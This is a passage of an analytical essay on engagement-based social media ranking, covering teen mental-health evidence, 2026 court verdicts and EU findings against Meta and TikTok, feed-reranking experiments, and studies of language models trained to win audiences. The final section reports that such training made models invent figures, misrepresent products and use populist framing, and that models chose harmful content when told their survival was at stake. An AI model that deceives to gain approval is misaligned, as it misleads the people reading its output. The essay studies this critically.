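In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the research and said it did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Christopher Ferguson's meta-analysis of 27 experiments (2024) likewise found no reliable effect on mental health. Other sceptics, such as the psychologist Candice Odgers, argue that distress leads teenagers to use social media more, and that researchers have mistaken this for evidence that social media causes distress.

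Haidt argues that depression among American teenagers rose sharply in the early 2010s, as smartphones and social media spread. He also argues that small experiments are bound to miss much of the harm, because a girl who quits Instagram by herself may lose touch with friends who still use it, whereas if her whole class quit, they would find other ways to meet. He and Zach Rausch also object that Ferguson combined breaks of a day with breaks of several weeks, although people may feel worse at first and better later.

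Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) used Facebook's gradual opening to American colleges between 2004 and 2006 as a natural experiment, comparing students whose college already had it with students whose college didn't yet. Facebook's arrival worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, apparently because students compared themselves with others. Facebook had no engagement-ranked feed in those years. If the finding is correct, social media can harm young people even without a recommender, and a ban on personalised feeds might leave some of the harm in place.

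The evidence makes it plausible that recommendations worsen existing problems for a vulnerable minority of young users, especially problems with body image. It doesn't show how large that minority is, or that recommenders caused the general rise in depression. No published experiment has randomly assigned teenagers to an engagement-based feed or a different one and followed their health for months. The platform companies could run such an experiment more easily than anyone else.

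### The Los Angeles verdict

Courts have to decide narrower questions without waiting for such an experiment. The first case of its kind to reach a jury in California concerned K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman who testified that she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said that recommendations, beauty filters and notifications had led to anxiety, depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts (The Washington Times, 2026). TikTok and Snap, which makes Snapchat, settled before the trial.

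On 25 March 2026 the jury answered questions about each remaining company. The questions on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube were whether the company had been negligent in its design or operation, whether this was "a substantial factor" in harming K.G.M., and whether it knew or should have known that the service was likely to be dangerous for a minor. The *Verdict Form* for Meta also included questions about whether the company had failed to warn of the danger and whether a reasonable company would have given a warning. K.G.M.'s mother had testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known of the risks earlier, according to the law firm Pearl Cohen's *California state court jury find Meta and Google liable for teen addiction*.

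The jury found against both companies on every count. It awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, the latter because it found that the companies had acted with malice. Meta's share was $4.2 million and Google's $1.8 million. The Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* reports that jurors split 10–2 on negligence. California civil verdicts require nine of twelve jurors to agree.

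A substantial factor must be more than a trivial cause of an injury, but it need not be the main one. The verdict is therefore compatible with both sides of the scientific dispute, because a jury can find that Instagram probably contributed to one woman's illness without deciding how it affects teenagers on average. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Found Liable in First Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) took the jury's nine days of deliberation as a sign of how hard it is to apportion blame.

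K.G.M.'s lawyers concentrated on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, which work the same way whatever the videos contain. They avoided arguing about particular posts because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, generally protects platforms from liability for what others publish on them. In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied Meta and Google's request for a new trial. She ruled that Section 230 does not cover a company's own design choices, and noted that the jury had repeatedly been told to disregard content. CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case* quotes her finding that there was substantial evidence of harm from Instagram's design "regardless of any of the content found on that platform".

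Design is fairly easy to separate from content for autoplay, but much harder for a recommender. An algorithm that fills a girl's feed with videos about weight loss is part of the design, yet any harm to her comes through the videos. The verdict therefore supports the claim that these services encourage compulsive use, but it provides almost no evidence about content drift, which the jury had to leave aside. American courts have not settled how to treat recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech and that Section 230 did not protect them, but other courts have taken the opposite view.

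Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said YouTube would also appeal. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) quotes Meta as saying that teen mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single ...". Meta also maintains that the plaintiff's case improperly sidestepped Section 230 and the First Amendment. Google has said that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. More than 1,600 plaintiffs have joined the consolidated California action, so the appeal matters far more to the companies than the $6 million.

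### The New Mexico verdict

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The state had sued under its consumer protection law, the Unfair Practices Act, and the jury had to decide whether Meta had misled the public about the safety of its platforms and taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience. The state did not have to prove that Meta had injured a particular child. The law allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation, so the jury must have counted at least 75,000 violations.

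The state's investigators had used a method similar to an audit, setting up accounts that posed as children and recording the sexual solicitations and explicit material the accounts received. Such accounts are better evidence of what a platform exposes children to than of how often it does so, but a court may not need to know the frequency to decide whether Meta's assurances were misleading.

The state also accused Meta of creating a public nuisance. It asked a judge to rule on that claim without a jury, and sought an order requiring changes to the platforms. Meta said it would appeal the verdict and told the Los Angeles Times that it remained confident in its "record of protecting teens online". Another trial against Meta opened in August 2026, when its appeal in Los Angeles was still at an early stage.

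### The European findings

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) places special duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks arising from their design, including their recommender systems. The risks they must assess include those to minors, public debate and people's physical and mental well-being. Article 35 requires them to reduce these risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. A platform can therefore break the law by assessing a risk carelessly, even if nobody has proved that the risk led to an injury.

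The European Commission, which enforces these duties, announced three findings on addictive design and rabbit holes during 2026. All three are preliminary.

| Date | Service | Subject | Main changes the Commission wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Addictive design | Phase out infinite scroll, add effective screen breaks, adapt the recommender |
| 10 July | Facebook and Instagram | Addictive design | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add screen breaks, make the recommender less engagement-oriented |
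| 6 November | TikTok | "Rabbit hole" effect | Rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, improve controls, test the algorithm regularly |

In February 2026 the European Commission accused TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*). It also considered TikTok's time limits too easy to dismiss, which fits the internal figures from Kentucky. TikTok called the preliminary findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Gizmodo, *EU says TikTok's addictive design likely violates the law*).

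In its July findings, the European Commission makes similar accusations against Meta. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) argues that autoplay, infinite scroll and personalised recommendations shift the brain into "autopilot mode". The Commission based its view on Meta's risk reports and internal data, published research and interviews with experts. A separate investigation into rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram continues.

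The legal commentary *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) argues that the legal basis of the Commission's findings against Meta is contestable and that the announcement is largely strategic and symbolic. The DSA does not mention infinite scroll, so the Commission has to show that Meta's own measures were inadequate and that the changes it wants are proportionate.

The November findings deal most directly with engagement-based ranking. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even if the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The Society for Computers and Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* reports that the Commission objects in particular to the algorithm giving more weight to viewing time than to a user's explicit request to see less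 of something. This puts what users watch ahead of what they say they want in the cases where the two are most likely to differ, such as when someone with an eating disorder may press "not interested" and still be unable to look away from the next video.

The proposed remedy would help such a person only if the system didn't infer the same interest from other behaviour. If TikTok ignored viewing time but kept counting likes, a teenager who liked weight-loss videos would still receive more of them. In the 2026 audit, TikTok largely stopped recommending videos about vaccination and climate change, even to accounts that had liked them, so the company evidently can limit repetition on some subjects. That audit did not cover sadness or body image, and the Commission's summary gives no figures on how often users fall into such loops.

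TikTok told Reuters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see, as quoted in Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. TikTok can now inspect the Commission's files and respond, as Meta can in its own case. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine either company up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) notes that the November case also has implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds.

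Outside researchers could help test such claims, and the DSA gives them a right to access public data to study systemic risks. Pecher and colleagues relied on this provision to run accounts that TikTok's terms of service forbid. The Society for Computers and Law's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA* reports that the Commission also issued preliminary findings in October 2025 on TikTok's handling of researchers' access to data. Public data would still not show what individual teenagers saw and how they felt afterwards, which Meta studied by combining its own records with a survey.

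## Field experiments that replaced the ranking

Researchers can change what a company's users see on a computer without the company's cooperation or access to its records. When someone opens X in a browser, the page requests a batch of posts from X's servers and displays them in the order received. A browser extension that the user has agreed to install can intercept the batch, send it to the researchers' server and give the page a reordered version.

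With this method, researchers can change the amount of hostility in a feed while leaving the rest largely unchanged, which a switch to a chronological feed cannot do. They can see whether a less divisive ranking changes people and whether it reduces engagement. However, the extension doesn't work in phone apps, where most social media use happens, and it can reorder only the few dozen posts that the platform has already sent. Scoring those posts takes a second or more, so researchers delay the control group's feed by the same amount.

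### More and less hostility on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used such an extension on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign and reported the results in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). They first described the experiment in a 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes and Partisan Animosity*.

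A small classifier picked out the political posts in each batch, and the language model GPT-3.5 checked them for eight attitudes that earlier research had identified as threats to democracy. These include dislike of the other party's supporters, support for political violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties, and dismissal of facts that favour the other side. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of these attitudes. About one in ten posts in participants' ordinary feeds met that threshold.

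The 1,256 participants used X as usual for three days. For the next seven, the researchers altered the feeds of those in the treatment groups. They ran two experiments side by side, each with its own control group. One (727 people) reduced exposure to hostile posts and the other (529 people) increased it.

To reduce exposure, the researchers moved each hostile post down by its position times its score times ten. A post in third place that expressed five of the eight attitudes dropped 150 places. Exposure fell by 91%. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news service that the team removed no posts, because of concerns about censorship. But the median participant looked at 94 posts a day, so a drop of 150 places comes close to removal for most people.

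Inserting hostile posts from the feeds of other participants on the same political side raised exposure to such posts by 23%. The table shows the effects relative to the control groups, on scales from 0 to 100.

| | Exposure reduced | Exposure increased |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other party, surveyed after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth toward the other party, asked within the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
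| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

All of these effects are statistically significant, but the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Neither change affected how calm or excited people felt. The effects on anger and sadness were gone by the survey after the experiment, so they were probably brief. Most participants noticed no change in their experience of X, and the rest guessed wrongly about what had changed, so they were probably not giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

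The two changes had similar effects, although one altered exposure about four times as much as the other. The similarity may be due to chance, given the wide margins of error. The added posts were also unusually hostile, because the researchers drew them from the 100 highest-scoring posts available. If the similarity is not due to chance, a platform could undo much of the benefit of demoting many milder posts by letting in a few extreme ones.

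The preprint reports no significant effect on visits, time on X, likes, replies or reshares. But Piccardi and colleagues had chosen their sample size to detect changes in feelings, so the experiment could easily have missed a real loss of engagement. Participants with less hostile feeds reshared 0.46% of the posts they viewed, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and liked 4.15%, compared with 4.96%. Participants with more hostile feeds reshared and liked posts at higher rates than the control group.

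In an exploratory analysis, political posts also drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than milder ones. If this holds generally, X's ranking may promote hostile posts mainly because they are political, and a platform could demote the hostile ones without losing the engagement that political posts bring.

### Five rankings on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was a larger and longer experiment. Stray and colleagues held a competition for alternative rankings, chose three entries and added two of their own. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the five rankings or to a control group that saw the platforms' normal feeds. Their browser extension applied the rankings to participants' Facebook, X and Reddit feeds between September 2024 and February 2025.

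Several of the rankings used some form of bridging, which means promoting what people on opposed sides both approve of. Suppose Republicans rate one post 5 out of 5 and Democrats rate it 2, while both groups rate another post 3. The first post has the higher average, but a bridging system can score each post by its lower rating, which puts the second post ahead, 3 to 2. To do well under such a system, authors have to consider how the other side will read them. X uses bridging to choose which user-written Community Notes to display on posts, and Meta has used it in ranking comments.

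The Diverse Approval ranking applied this idea most directly. It replaced posts about political and social issues with others that a language model predicted both an average Republican and an average Democrat would find valuable, interesting and engaging. The team did not systematically check these predictions against real people's views.

Uprank Bridging used the term more loosely. It moved up posts and comments whose wording suggested reasoning, compassion, curiosity, respect, shared interests or personal experience, according to classifiers built by Google's Jigsaw unit. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also moved hostile wording down:

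**score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity**

Each term is an average of several classifier scores. "Persuasion" covers fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating, moral outrage and language that casts people as outsiders, while "toxicity" includes insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity. This ranking therefore demoted some tactics that could make a post manipulative.

Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed, favouring posts that contradict common ideas about the parties, such as one in which a well-known liberal expresses doubts about immigration. Add News kept every existing post and added others from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics. The added posts matched topics the user had already been seeing and made up at most 15% of the feed.

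The table gives each ranking's effect on affective polarisation, in standard deviations, and on active time, in minutes per day.

| | Polarisation | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015* | −0.30* | +0.15* | −0.19* |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020* | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011* | +0.06* | −0.51 | +0.01* |
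| Add News | −0.044 | −0.38 | +0.19* | −0.04* |
| All five, as reported | −0.027 | −0.37 | +0.32 | −0.20 |

*Could be due to chance.

Overall, affective polarisation fell by about 0.03 SD. On a 100-degree thermometer, the gap between participants' feelings toward the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40, although this result alone could be due to chance. About half the narrowing came from participants feeling cooler toward their own party. Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 in the experiment on X, but the 2.1 is the change in warmth toward the other party only.

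The rankings did not significantly change well-being, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence, nor did they significantly improve knowledge of the news, even among participants who received extra news. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD, on an index of whether they had learned something useful, felt a meaningful connection or seen something that affected them badly. The decline was largest with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, perhaps because news is often unpleasant and people dislike having their assumptions contradicted.

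The evidence for less polarisation is only moderately strong. The team tested ten main outcomes, and with ten independent tests there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear significant even if nothing changed. Allowing for this, the evidence that users' experiences worsened is stronger than the evidence that polarisation fell. But all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, and the experiment on X had already found a similar effect.

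Diverse Approval, the ranking that used bridging in its strict sense, had the smallest effect on polarisation and reduced time on X by half a minute a day. The two rankings with significant effects demoted hostile wording or added news. The sample was too small to show that any of the five rankings worked better than another, but the experiment does not support the idea that approval from both sides is the crucial factor.

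### What a calmer feed costs

Stray and colleagues describe the effects on engagement as small and sometimes positive. The effects are small in minutes, but participants spent only about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook in their browsers, so a loss of 0.37 minutes is nearly 7%. Time spent fell by about 11% on Reddit and rose by about 11% on X. Platforms value much smaller gains, so none would consider a 7% fall minor. Some of the lost time may have moved to participants' phones, where the extension could not record it.

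The overall figures for time also need care because they almost match the supplement's figures for the two Jigsaw-based rankings alone. A simple average of all five rankings would give losses of 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit, and a gain of only 0.13 on X. The match probably arises because the statistical model compares people who are the same number of days past their start date on the same calendar day, and the control group's start dates match only those of the two rankings that began in early September. The reported gain of 0.32 minutes on X is therefore probably little evidence about the other three rankings, one of which clearly reduced time there.

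Nobody has explained the gain on X with several rankings. It suggests that X's own ranking was not getting as much of these users' time as it could have, so a less divisive feed need not always reduce engagement, although on Facebook it usually did. A company would have to test its own feed to find out, and might have to accept lower engagement.

### Whether 0.03 standard deviations matters

An effect of 0.027 SD would move a person at the median by about one percentile point, which is too little for anyone to notice in themselves but could still add up across a platform. If polarisation follows a bell curve and every user shifts down by that amount, the share of people more than two standard deviations above the original average falls from 2.28% to 2.13%. Among 100 million users, that is roughly 140,000 fewer highly polarised people.

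The effect might be larger if a whole platform adopted such a ranking. Besides changing authors' incentives, the ranking would reach phones as well as browsers, and less polarised users might share less polarising posts. The experiment could not measure any of this. In its announcement, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team goes further and calls the effects of an algorithmic change permanent and potentially compounding. By the final survey in January 2025, participants had used the new rankings for only about three to four months. Some of the novelty could have worn off by then, but the results do not show that the effect would grow or last for years.

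Both teams also express their results as years of rising polarisation reversed, about two and a half in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge and three in the experiment on X. This makes a small effect easier to picture, but it can mislead because polarisation has risen for decades for many reasons, and a single change in ranking may lower it slightly once while the rise continues. Slightly warmer feelings also might not make politics less dangerous. Researchers disagree about whether affective polarisation leads to political violence, and support for such violence did not fall in this experiment.

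The effect is small but probably worth having if the downsides for users are minor. It is consistent with the null results from Facebook's 2020 experiments, which could have missed an effect of this size.

### Desktop volunteers and ordinary users

More than 250,000 people started the screening survey for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. About 17,000 installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, and 3,739 answered the final survey. At least 30% of participants' social media use had to be on a computer, and most participants leaned towards the Democrats. People dropped out of the surveys at similar rates whichever ranking they had, so the comparison between groups remains fair. However, those who stayed may react differently from people who scroll mainly on a phone or would never install a researcher's software.

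The political imbalance is probably less serious, since neither experiment found a clear difference between Democrats and Republicans in how far their feelings changed. The experiment on X accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those screened. Someone who uses X mainly to follow football has few hostile political posts to lose, so the average effect across all users would probably be smaller. Both experiments took place around a bitterly contested American election, so the results may not hold in quieter times or other countries.

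### Changing people for the better

A ranking designed to make people feel warmer toward their opponents is an attempt to influence them, and most participants on X did not notice it. Showing someone fewer insults does not deceive them, but Challenging Stereotypes is a harder case because it deliberately selects unusual examples. A reader could come away thinking that liberals who doubt immigration are common. Its designers reply, in effect, that people already believe the other side to be more extreme than it is, so surprising examples bring them closer to the truth. That defence fails if a feed contains so many of these posts that they replace one false impression with another. A platform could partly answer the objection by telling users what the ranking is for and letting them turn it off.

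Some members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are trying to offer such a choice. When they announced their results, they were building GreenEarth, an open-source recommender system that would let users of Bluesky and other apps on the same protocol select or create prosocial feeds outside an experiment. But people who choose a calmer feed may be those who need it least, and authors will have little reason to write differently unless a large part of their audience makes the same choice.

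## Language models trained to win an audience

Researchers can directly test how training a language model on an audience's preferences changes what it writes. El and Zou did this in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) with two open models of about eight billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They report that modest gains in popularity came with much larger rises in deception. The harm is real in most of their tests, but it is less consistent than their abstract suggests, and it probably did little to win the audience over.

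### Three contests for a simulated audience

The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts from news articles. Each prompt included instructions to be accurate as well as appealing. For social media, the instruction was to write a post "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts".

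The audience was another language model, GPT-4o mini, which played 20 characters from films, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter British actor who hates being typecast. Each persona read two drafts on the same subject, wrote down its thoughts and chose the draft it would like, buy or vote for. The draft chosen by the majority won.

The personas had to choose between two pitches for the same product, so a "sale" in this experiment is a preference for one pitch over the other. The results can't show whether a trained model would sell more products overall.

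After training, each model competed against its untrained version. A larger model, GPT-4o, then checked the texts with five probes, each a yes-or-no question about a particular harm. Two of them, one for speeches and one for posts, test whether the text introduces any number that is missing from the source, which El and Zou count as disinformation. The other three test for misrepresentation in sales pitches, populist language in speeches, and encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts in posts.

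### Learning from votes and from comments

El and Zou trained the models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning discards the losing draft and trains the model to make the winning one more probable:

**loss = −log P(winning draft | task)**

Here P is the probability that the model gives to the draft. Training lowers the loss by raising P, and doubling P lowers the loss by about 0.69. The formula doesn't include the reason the draft won, so if it won because of its vivid opening but also contained a wrong number, the model learns to imitate both.

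Text feedback adds a second task, in which the model also learns to predict what the personas thought of the two drafts:

**loss = −log P(winning draft | task) − λ × sum of log P(a persona's thoughts | task, both drafts)**

The weight λ sets how much the second task counts. A comment such as "I'd like to know what it's made of" gives the model more information than a vote. El and Zou acknowledge that it may also teach the model to write in the style that GPT-4o mini favours. When they trained GPT-4o mini itself on the sales and social media tasks, with the film characters as the audience, text feedback did worse than rejection fine-tuning. This may be because the model could have written the comments itself and so had little to learn from them.

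Such training takes only one or two hours on a single high-end processor per model and task. OpenAI's fine-tuning service refused the election task as unsafe but accepted the other two.

### What changed after training

The table shows the percentage of contests that each trained model won against its untrained version, where 50% means no gain, and the percentage of its texts that the probes flagged. Each figure is the average of three runs.

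| | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: contests won | – | 50.1 | 50.5 | – | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| Misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: contests won | – | 52.4 | 53.0 | – | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| Disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
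| Populist language | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 24.4 | 25.0 |
| Social media: contests won | – | 55.4 | 57.5 | – | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| Disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

The best-known result is that the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% under text feedback, an increase of 188.6%, or about three percentage points. The rates are multiples of 1/1,024, so each run probably tested 1,024 posts, and the number with an unsupported figure rose from about 17 to 49. A Language Log reader had some reason to mock the "spurious precision" of the 188.6%.

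On the same task, Llama won more contests after training, but its disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% instead of rising. If the personas had reliably preferred invented numbers, both models should have learned to invent more of them.

In sales, rejection fine-tuning raised Qwen's misrepresentation by 57% but brought almost no competitive gain, as the model won only 50.1% of contests.

The flagged texts also vary a good deal in seriousness. The original description of a watch case did not mention its material. The untrained model (Qwen or Llama) also omitted it, the version trained with rejection fine-tuning wrote "high-quality materials", and the version trained with text feedback wrote "soft and flexible silicone". The silicone claim is manipulation in the sense used here, since it may lead someone to buy the case for a false reason. In a post about a bombing in Pakistan, the text-feedback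 version gave the death toll as 80 instead of "at least 78", which is wrong but would hardly change a reader's view.

Populist language is harder to judge because the probe checks for charged phrases such as "fight for the people", which a candidate can use while giving honest reasons. Some of it may also come from the source biographies, one of which has a candidate promising to fight for conservative principles. It is more troubling that training introduced an enemy, turning a "defender of our Constitution" into an opponent of "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution".

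### The abstract and the tables

For each task, the abstract pairs a gain with the harm that supposedly came with it, but two of the three pairs combine results from different models or training methods.

| | Gain in the abstract | Source of the gain | Harm in the abstract | Source of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 14.0% more deceptive marketing | Llama, text feedback |
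| Elections | 4.9% | Llama, text feedback | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populism | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning |
| Social media | 7.5% | Qwen, text feedback | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more unsafe encouragement | Qwen, text feedback |

The Llama model that gained 6.3 points in sales misrepresented products only 5.7% more often. The one that gained 4.9 points in elections produced 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populist language, so the mismatch does not always exaggerate the harm. But no single trained model produced the abstract's combination of figures for either sales or elections. The social media figures do all come from one model, the one with the largest rise in disinformation. The abstract on the website of ICML, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper for 2026, still has the same numbers.

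### A second audience

El and Zou repeated the experiment with personas defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models won about as often as before, or more often, but several harms were weaker. Populist language rose by 19.3% on average and misrepresentation by 18.0%. Disinformation in speeches did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%.

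After rejection fine-tuning for this audience, Llama won 55.1% of social media contests and produced 25% less disinformation, while Qwen won 54% of election contests and produced 12% less. These results are evidence against a fixed trade-off between winning and honesty.

The second set of results also casts doubt on the size of the most famous result, a 189% rise in disinformation. Untrained Qwen put unsupported numbers in 1.66% of its posts in the first set of tests and in 2.70% in the second. Its prompt said nothing about the audience, so the two rates should have been about the same. After text feedback, the rate was 4.79% in both sets. The rise was 189% with the first audience and 77% with the second only because the starting rates differed.

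### How much selection can explain

Choosing winners can raise the share of false drafts even if nobody wants falsehood, and simple arithmetic shows by how much. Suppose a share *f* of a model's drafts is false, and a false draft beats a true one with probability *q*. If the model writes two drafts independently, both are false with probability *f*², and the winner is then certain to be false. One draft is false and the other true with probability 2*f*(1 − *f*), and the false one wins a share *q* of those contests. So

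**share of winners that are false = f² + 2f(1 − f)q**

If the audience is indifferent to falsehood, *q* is 0.5 and the share stays at *f*. If *f* is 1.66%, a *q* of 0.6 raises the share to 1.99%. If false drafts always won, the share would roughly double to 3.29%, so a model that reproduced its winners exactly could not exceed that after one round of selection.

Most of the results from rejection fine-tuning are within this limit. A *q* of about 0.62 would account for the extra disinformation in Qwen's speeches, and 0.64 for Llama's. For Llama's social media posts, *q* would have to be about 0.42, which would mean the personas slightly preferred accurate drafts.

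Qwen's social media posts are the exception. Rejection fine-tuning brought their disinformation to 3.97%, above the maximum of 3.29%, although one of the three runs was just below it at 3.23%. Text feedback brought it to 4.79%, but the maximum does not strictly apply there because the model also learned from the personas' comments.

One possible reason is that the model generalised beyond the winning drafts. In the bombing example, the untrained model gave no casualty figures, but both trained versions did. If a model learns that its audience likes figures, it will include more of them and get some wrong, even if every winning draft was accurate.

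*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar side effect in language models that solved arithmetic problems. The experiment replaced bankrupt agents with altered copies of successful ones. In a market that charged for each token (a short piece of text), the agents became brief, but only 10% of their answers were correct, compared with 94% in a market that rewarded accuracy. The per-token market rewarded brevity, and accuracy fell along with length even though the market gave no reward for wrong answers.

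Errors in training data can also affect a model's behaviour on other subjects. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on flawed answers about code or medicine became more dishonest on unrelated subjects, and that some of this risk remained when only a small share of the data was flawed. A few false winners could perhaps have had a similar effect on Qwen.

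Fine-tuning might do some damage whatever the audience prefers. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned models, reports misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on harmless but unpopular tastes in art and music. This explanation seems weaker for rejection fine-tuning, because the model learns from its own drafts, which are not unusual for it. Researchers could test the explanation by training another copy on a randomly chosen draft from each pair. Pilgrim and colleagues included a comparable condition without selection, but El and Zou did not.

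The excess could also come from the measurements. The articles used for training may have led to more invented numbers than those used for testing. If untrained Qwen's true rate was closer to the 2.70% measured in the second set of tests, the maximum after selection would be 5.3%, and a *q* of 0.74 would be enough to produce 3.97%. The probe may also wrongly flag some legitimate numbers, such as a total a reader could work out from the article. It would do so more often if trained models used more numbers. The published results do not show which of these is right, or whether several are.

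### Whether deception won the contests

Even in Qwen's case, false posts can explain only a minority of the gain. They made up 4.79% of its posts after text feedback. If each of them won a contest that an accurate post would have had an even chance of winning, they would add 2.4 percentage points, but Qwen gained 7.5. The rest must have come from something else, such as livelier writing or more detail.

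In the only test with people, El and Zou asked participants to choose between pairs of pitches for 49 products, one by an untrained model and one by its trained version. The 38 participants who passed the attention checks preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to its 55.9% win rate among the simulated personas. El and Zou treated the choices as independent, which overstates the certainty of the result because each participant made many of them.

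However, the probe flagged only 2.6% of this model's pitches, so probably only one or two of the 49 misrepresented a product, and the participants were choosing almost entirely between honest pitches. They did not judge speeches or posts, and nobody measured whether they believed anything false afterwards. The paper concludes that its gains transfer to real audiences, but it has shown this only for the appeal of sales pitches.

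Real customers might punish deception more than the personas did, since they can look up a product or return it. The newsletter article *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment* calls the small number of simulated personas a significant limitation. To support simulating people with language models, El and Zou cite Anthis (2025), a position paper that considers the method promising but acknowledges that results so far have cast doubt on whether accurate and verifiable simulation is possible.

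El and Zou have a good reply for the case where shoppers leave purchases to AI assistants. The real audience will then be a language model too, so a simulated audience will resemble it closely. A seller's model could learn what persuades the assistant, regardless of what the shopper would think of the pitch.

Deceptive or harmful content may also be unprofitable. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten models chose which memes to trade in a simulated market. When researchers told the models that their survival was at stake, they chose harmful content 14.8 percentage points more often on average, without any training. Yet agents that behaved ethically earned more. The models had overestimated the economic value of harmful content. Training on real sales might correct this mistake, while training on a simulated audience could reinforce it.

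### Training on a simulated network

In another experiment, the audience was a whole social network, and each user's decision to engage followed a simple rule. Coppolillo, Cinus and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement-Driven Content Generation with Large Language Models*, trained Google's small Gemma-2B model to complete sentences such as "Cats are the most…". A classifier scored the sentiment of each text from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and each simulated user had an opinion on the same scale. Someone who saw the post engaged with it if

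**|sentiment of the post − opinion of the user| ≤ 0.2**

and the post then reached that person's followers. Suppose three users have opinions of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.3. A post with a sentiment of 0.9 would engage none of them, while one with a sentiment of 0.2 would engage all three if it reached them. After the post had spread as far as it could, the model received

**reward = √(readability score × number of users who engaged)**

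The readability score was meant to prevent gibberish, but it does not measure whether a text makes sense. It estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs, so it rewards longer words and sentences. The training also penalised the model for moving too far from its original way of writing.

The model kept its usual positive tone where most users had positive opinions, but wrote negative posts where most had negative ones. In most set-ups, it came close to the greatest reach possible. It did as well as much larger models without this training in positive networks, and better in the others. However, the larger models received no information about the users' opinions, so the comparison favoured the trained model.

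Coppolillo and colleagues also used Twitter data on the 2016 referendums on Brexit and the Italian constitution. On the full Brexit network, prominent Leave supporters biased the model towards Leave, so the researchers trained it separately on the largest Leave and Remain communities. It learned to write for each, though more slowly for Remain.

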